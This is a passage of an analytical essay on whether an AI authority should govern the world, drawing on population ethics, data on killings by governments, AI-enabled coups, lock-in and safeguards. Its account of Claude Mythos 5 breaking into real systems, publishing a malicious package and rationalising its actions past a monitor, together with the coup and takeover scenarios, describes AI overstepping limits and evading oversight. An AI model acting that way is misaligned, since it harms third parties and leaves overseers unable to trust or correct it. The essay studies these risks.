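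If seven of the eight extra children in the village were happy and one was miserable, only the miserable one would count under the simplest version of the asymmetry. Chappell and colleagues point out that some lives in any large population will be terrible, so this view implies that it would be better for nobody to exist, even if almost everyone had an excellent life. An AI authority that believed this might decide to end trauma by stopping people from having children. Many philosophers who would welcome human extinction rule out bringing it about by causing suffering, cutting lives short or violating rights, Torres notes, but an AI might not accept those limits.

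Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome that causes severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Such an outcome need not affect most people. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a trillion of those minds lived in agony, ten trillion would be suffering, more than 1,000 times the number of people alive today.

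Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent AI could cause or prevent extreme suffering. An AI authority might stop anyone from creating minds that suffer, or create them itself because they were useful. Someone who gives suffering priority could therefore care more about how the AI would treat digital minds than about its effect on murder rates. Sotala and Gloor expect people to disagree about whether extinction or extreme suffering is worse, so they recommend looking for measures that reduce one without increasing the other.

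### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* that the total view was already putting humanity in danger. He wrote that a large fraction of the people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean heavily towards utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. He added that most of the utilitarians working on the most advanced AI favour the total view.

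Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, so if AIs can feel, their pleasure matters as much as a human's. AIs might also get far more pleasure from the same resources and be much easier to multiply. Giving them everything might then produce the most total well-being. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium.

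Hendrycks then imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control. Utilitarians who thought this would lock in a much worse future might release AIs that could take over, and accept some risk that everyone would die. He cites Matthew Adelstein's case for handing power to reflective AIs as a sign that this is plausible. Hendrycks thinks the US government should eventually stop utilitarian ideas from guiding the development of AI.

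The evidence that anyone would act this way is thin. Hendrycks relies heavily on personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism. He also quotes one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

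A utilitarian can reply that an AI with the wrong aims would not fill the universe with happiness, so utilitarians have as much reason as anyone to keep it from taking over. Nobody yet knows whether AIs can feel anything, or whether their lives would be good if they could. Leaving the Earth to people would also sacrifice very little, since a civilisation that spread through space might reach tens of millions of galaxies. An unpopular conclusion does not refute impartiality, since many slaveholders would have found impartiality unwelcome too.

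These replies make it unlikely that a careful utilitarian would want to replace humanity soon, but they do not fully answer Hendrycks, who asks what utilitarians would do if they had to choose between human survival and a vast number of happy AIs. Adopting the average view would not help, because a small population of blissful AIs would have a higher average than humanity does. A person-affecting utilitarian has a better answer, because killing people harms them, while AIs that are never built lose nothing. A utilitarian who is unsure which view is right also has a better answer. Chappell and colleagues recommend acting on a compromise between the plausible theories, which would be a reason not to risk everyone's lives on one theory.

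In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes that each agent should multiply everyone's well-being by how connected they are to the agent, and add up the results. Connection depends on how much of the agent's pattern of memories, relationships and traits someone else carries. If many beings carry the same part of the pattern, they share the weight it adds. A hundred trillion nearly identical AIs with barely tolerable lives would therefore count for little beside a billion joyful humans.

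Splitting the credit has its own problems. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that it would imply that if Bob is being tortured, creating a million copies of him who are also being tortured would hardly make things worse. On Hendrycks's own rough figures, each person should also care about themselves about 360 billion times as much as they care about a foreign stranger.

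Eigenism would be an especially risky philosophy for an AI ruler. Hendrycks wants AIs to form close ties with particular people so that they have a reason to protect them, but one of the main arguments for AI rule was that a machine would have no favourites. He does say officials should judge policies from the standpoint of their whole community, but under a world authority, people who had little in common with everyone else might still count for less.

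### What would reverse each verdict

The verdicts below are for the village with eight extra births, except in two rows. The row on total suffering uses the middle estimates for the whole world, and the row on torture assumes one victim under AI rule and two under the present government.

| View | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | AI rule, by 59,724 to 59,680 | One fewer birth |
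| Average, ignoring past generations | Present government, by 59.68 to 59.25 | Quality of life falling by less than about 0.004 instead of 0.01 |
| Critical level of 40 | Present government, by 19,680 to 19,404 | 15 more births |
| Critical range from 0 to 40 | Neither is better | 15 more births for AI rule to win, or one fewer for the present government to win |
| Person-affecting | Present government, because existing villagers lose 430 healthy years | Quality of life falling by less than about 0.004 instead of 0.01 |
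| Least total suffering | Present governments, because detention does more harm than the relief from war trauma does good | Fewer than about 35 million extra people in detention |
| Nothing outweighs torture | AI rule | Two more torture victims under AI rule |
| Eigenism | Depends on who is judging | Closer ties to the murder victims, or to the people who would live under surveillance |

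## Error, abuse and the difficulty of reversal

Most of the calculations so far assume that the authority works as its founders intend. If it doesn't, people will live under a government that has disarmed them and that they cannot remove. Human governments in that position have killed enormous numbers of people with much weaker tools.

### Killing by governments

The American political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for murder by government, including deaths from hunger or forced labour for which officials are to blame. He estimated in *20th Century Democide* that governments killed almost 170 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the roughly 38.5 million who died in battle. Communist governments and Nazi Germany killed most of the 170 million. The Khmer Rouge killed over 31 per cent of Cambodia's people in less than four years. Democracies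 accounted for about 1 per cent of the total, and most of their victims were foreigners in wartime, such as civilians in bombed cities.

A later note to *20th Century Democide* raised the figure for the whole century to 262 million, because Rummel had decided to count 38 million deaths in the famine under Mao and another 50 million in European colonies. The total depends heavily on which deaths count as murder.

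Critics' more basic complaint is that many of the estimates Rummel used were little better than guesses. He collected over 8,100 estimates, worked out a lowest and highest plausible figure for each regime, and settled on a number in between. Mixing guesses with careful counts in this way can make the result less accurate than the careful counts alone. For example, he thought Soviet labour camps had probably killed almost 40 million people. Soviet records that historians have since studied list fewer than 2 million deaths in the camps and labour colonies from 1930 to 1953. The records are incomplete, partly because guards released some prisoners who were about to die, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

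Even if Rummel's original total for murders by governments were four times too high, governments would have murdered about 42 million people, still more than his figure for deaths in battle. An authority that prevented nine-tenths of today's violent deaths would take 72 years to save that many people, or 286 years if his original total were correct.

A government can kill on this scale because it faces few of the obstacles that stop other killers. A murderer has to worry about the police, and an army at war has to fight another army. A government that has disarmed its people controls the police and may also control food and travel. During the famine of 1932 and 1933, Soviet police prevented starving Ukrainian peasants from leaving to look for food.

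Norway's government also has a monopoly on force, but it doesn't massacre its citizens. Rummel argues that parties, churches, unions and newspapers in a democracy have competing interests, so leaders find it hard to unite enough people behind a mass killing. Someone would also probably tell a journalist. The authority in the scenario breaks up parties and clubs and has few human officials who could leak anything.

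Rummel's evidence comes from human rulers, though, and many of the worst were trying to remake society. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that such governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. An AI that aimed only to prevent killing would have no reason to remake people in this way, and might need very little violence. An AI with more ambitious moral aims might have the same reason for brutality that Mao had.

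### The wrong aims

An AI authority could fail because its aims were wrong from the start. The philosopher D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists what people would have to be sure of before they could trust an AI's morals:

1. The moral rules they chose are correct.
2. The training really gave the AI those rules.
3. The AI can apply the rules to actual cases.
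4. Where it can't apply them directly, its approximations are good enough.

If people were 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and the claims were independent, they should be only 66 per cent sure that all four are true. D'Alessandro warns that a moral AI may not be a safe one. An AI that tried to do the most good overall might sacrifice human test subjects if enough other people would benefit.

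Some of the best evidence on how far people can trust current models comes from security tests that went wrong. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company then found a fourth incident, and in September it published an assessment of what had happened. Each test required a model to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

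In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

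Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic re-ran the test from several points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. When the company recreated the test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

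The failures of the safety checks are as worrying as the model's behaviour. Audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company later tested a new AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

These conditions were unusual because the models had orders to attack something and were running without their normal safeguards. They stuck to the task, hid nothing and did not work together. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning has become less common in newer models. But the configuration mistake doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after British government testers had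 deliberately given it access.

A ruler that reasoned like Mythos 5 would be dangerous even if its real goal were to prevent violence. If it wrongly concluded that a funeral procession was a militia, it could explain away the coffin, the priest and the children, and the system meant to check its decisions might accept the explanation.

### A few people in control

Better training would not solve the problem if the wrong people were giving the orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) begins from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fire the guns and clerks have to process the arrests, and if enough of them refuse, the dictator falls. Advanced AI could replace them, and the authors see three ways in which a small group might use it to take power:

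- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- The head of an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty. Those systems build the next generation with the same loyalty, and so on until one of them is running an army's robots.
- A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or hack into military systems.

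The danger exists whether or not researchers learn to align AI. If they do learn, someone could align it to a single person.

Such a ruler would no longer have to worry about human guards giving way, as one did in East Germany. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) notes that the Stasi employed around 90,000 people, besides its informers, to watch a population of about 16 million. One of those employees, Harald Jäger, was in charge of a Berlin border crossing on the night of 9 November 1989. A huge crowd had gathered and his superiors would not give him clear orders, so he opened the gate. If its makers had trained it to keep the gate shut, an AI guard could have done so without clear orders or courage.

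Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, checking it for secret loyalties and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against a single centralised AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. An authority that controlled every army would be an extreme case of such centralisation. Anyone who secretly controlled it would already command all those armies, without having to win over even a few battalions as past plotters did.

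Splitting the night watchman into one system that decides, one that checks and one that acts, as Eric Neyman suggests, would make this harder. It would help much less if the same company trained all three.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept using people would fall behind those that switched to AI.

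Rentier states are a real example of governments that depend little on their citizens, because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing them. Such a state can ignore most of its people as long as it pays off the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same, and if its soldiers were AIs, it would have no army to pay off.

Rule by AI could feel like good government for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might have less crime and corruption and better public services. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them. The police would be able to prevent riots as well as murders, so people would lose revolution as a last resort. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

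Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks politics is missing from this story, in which every change makes the next one more likely and nobody successfully fights back. But people who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government organise, and their fears can change events before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

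The political fight over AI in 2026 supports Jedlička and makes it less likely that people will gradually lose power without noticing. But his objection is strongest before anyone hands over the police and the army, when people can still refuse. Afterward, the authority in the scenario would be able to stop them from reversing the decision.

### Why it might last

Tyrannies have usually ended when the ruler died, another country defeated them or their own people stopped obeying. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and that both the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world has been lucky.

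Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes is succession. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it. But while freer countries exist, a regime that doesn't let promising officials learn from them will fall behind. Some of the officials who do learn from them stop believing in the regime. Caplan therefore fears any technology that makes succession easier and any move towards world government. AI rule over the whole world would combine the two, because the ruler would never die and there would be no foreign country to learn from.

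In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and said he would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one. He admits that such numbers involve a lot of guesswork, but the direction of the change matters for AI rule. Caplan thinks world government could cause a worse catastrophe than the ones it is supposed to prevent.

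In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could make a regime almost permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work that people can. The regime would need to do roughly this:

1. Train AI systems that understand its aims well enough to apply them to new cases.
2. Store many copies in different places and compare them regularly, so that it can correct any errors.
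3. When circumstances change, start up an old copy and ask whether the present rulers are still following the original aims. If they are not, replace them.
4. Use AI for all the policing and soldiering, so that no human guards can change sides.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant world government of this kind could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though they do not argue that one will. Holden Karnofsky relies on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that it is among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

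A regime could be a disaster even if it lasted 200 years rather than a million, because everyone alive when it began would die under it, and so would their grandchildren. The method would also preserve mistakes. If the founders described their aims badly, every copy would contain the same bad description, so comparing the copies would not reveal the error.

### How much risk to accept

In the original scenario, AI rule saves about 600,000 lives a year, or 30 million over 50 years. Suppose that if it fails, it kills 1 billion people. If *S* is the number of lives that success saves, *F* is the number that failure costs and *p* is the chance of failure, the expected gains and losses are equal when:

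(1 − *p*) × *S* = *p* × *F*, so *p* = *S* / (*S* + *F*)

With these numbers, *p* is 30 ÷ 1,030, or about 3 per cent. If the chance of failure is higher than that, AI rule can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

The threshold rises if human rule carries a risk of nuclear war that AI rule would remove. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills 2 billion people means an expected 100 million deaths over 50 years, and a 1 per cent yearly chance means 1 billion. Adding these deaths to the 30 million raises the threshold to about 12 per cent in the first case and about 50 per cent in the second.

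The figure of 1 billion for a failure is only an assumption. If Rummel was right, governments killed about 6 per cent as many people as were alive at an average moment between 1900 and 1987, and 6 per cent of today's population is about 500 million. The Khmer Rouge's share would be about 2.5 billion. The highest acceptable chance of failure in each case is:

| Deaths if AI rule fails | No nuclear risk | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
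|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5.7% | 21% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 2.9% | 12% | 51% |
| 2.5 billion | 1.2% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Everyone (8.2 billion) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11% |

These thresholds favour AI rule because they count only deaths. If AI rule lowered quality of life by the middle estimate, even success would be worthwhile only in the last column. A war over the handover would also count as a failure, even if the authority never came to power. If a narrow AI that disarmed missiles could remove the nuclear risk, giving it the power to police murder as well would save at most another 19 million lives over 50 years. That would justify adding less than two percentage points to the chance of a failure that killed a billion people.

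Nobody can confidently say what the chance of failure is. But someone who was 66 per cent sure that an AI's morals were good, as in the example above, would be far from meeting most of these thresholds, unless the AI had safeguards that would prevent a massacre even if its morals were bad.

### Human rule can fail too

Defenders of AI rule can reply that refusing it is also risky. People might destroy themselves with an engineered plague, or a human dictator might use AI to rule forever. The coups that Forethought describes could happen even in a country that had rejected AI rule. If Mowshowitz is right that the alternatives to handover are unstable, people may lose control whatever they choose.

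This is a good reply. If human rule had a 10 per cent chance over 50 years of a disaster that killed a billion people, and AI rule would prevent it, the threshold would rise from 3 per cent to about 12 per cent, as it did for the smaller nuclear risk. But defenders can count only disasters that AI rule would prevent. Building one AI that commands every army could make it more likely that a small group takes control of powerful AI.

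D’Alessandro favours putting safety first partly because people can generally undo safety measures but can't undo extinction. Refusing AI rule is likewise easier to reverse than accepting it. In the original scenario, waiting ten years would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Waiting would still be worthwhile if research during those years reduced the chance of a failure that killed a billion people by more than 0.6 percentage points. With a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, the reduction would have to be about 2.6 points, and with a 1 per cent risk about 21. Someone who thinks nuclear war is that likely has much less reason to wait.

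### Trial periods

A trial seems an obvious way to reduce the risk. One province could try AI rule for five years, with an agreement that its people would then decide whether to keep it. This would be a good way to detect everyday mistakes. If the authority detained 10,000 people, investigators could find out how many were innocent, and a survey could measure how well everyone else slept.

A trial would reveal much less about rare disasters. Suppose the chance of failure is the same every year. Even if that chance were 45 per cent, the authority would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through five years without a failure. To be equally sure that the chance of a failure over 50 years was below 3 per cent, people would need about 4,900 years without one. They couldn't speed this up by testing 100 provinces at once, because the same AI would be running all of them. An AI with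 bad aims might also behave well in every province until it controlled the world.

The province would also have to be able to end the trial. After five years without work, its police officers and judges might have moved away or forgotten how to do their jobs. Keeping them in practice would be expensive, and voters who had enjoyed five safe years might not see the point.

### Human vetoes

Another safeguard would be to let people veto the AI's decisions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control can change the goals later, find out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. A veto can fail at any of these points. A council of judges that knows only what the AI chooses to tell it will probably approve whatever the AI wants. If the council has two minutes to decide whether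 to let a drone destroy a missile launcher, it can do little more than guess.

Detention is easier to review because it is slower. On the middle estimate, the authority would hold an extra 82 million people. If a judge spent an hour on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year, about 41,000 judges could review every case annually, which the world could easily afford. The judges would need their own investigators, and the authority would have to release anyone they ordered freed.

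A veto over the AI's efforts to stop wars is harder to design. If any major power could use it, a president planning an invasion could veto the attempt to stop him. If all the powers had to agree, any one of them could block the veto, as with Neyman's rule for shutting down the watchman. Chin and colleagues point out that a group can lose control because its members can't come together to choose a goal, and governments that need an AI to keep them from fighting may well have that problem.

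It would be safer for the authority's power to expire unless people renewed it. England did something like this with its army. From 1689, Parliament passed a series of Mutiny Acts, each usually lasting a year, and without a current one the army could not lawfully enforce discipline in peacetime. An AI's weapons could similarly require new electronic keys every year, held by elected governments. If those governments disagreed or did nothing, the weapons would stop working.

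This scheme would leave people with a government they could overturn, so it would no longer be full AI rule. They would be somewhat less protected, because an invader could wait for a year when the governments failed to agree. The scheme would also work only if the AI couldn't get the keys itself. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, and when it couldn't get one, it found another way in.
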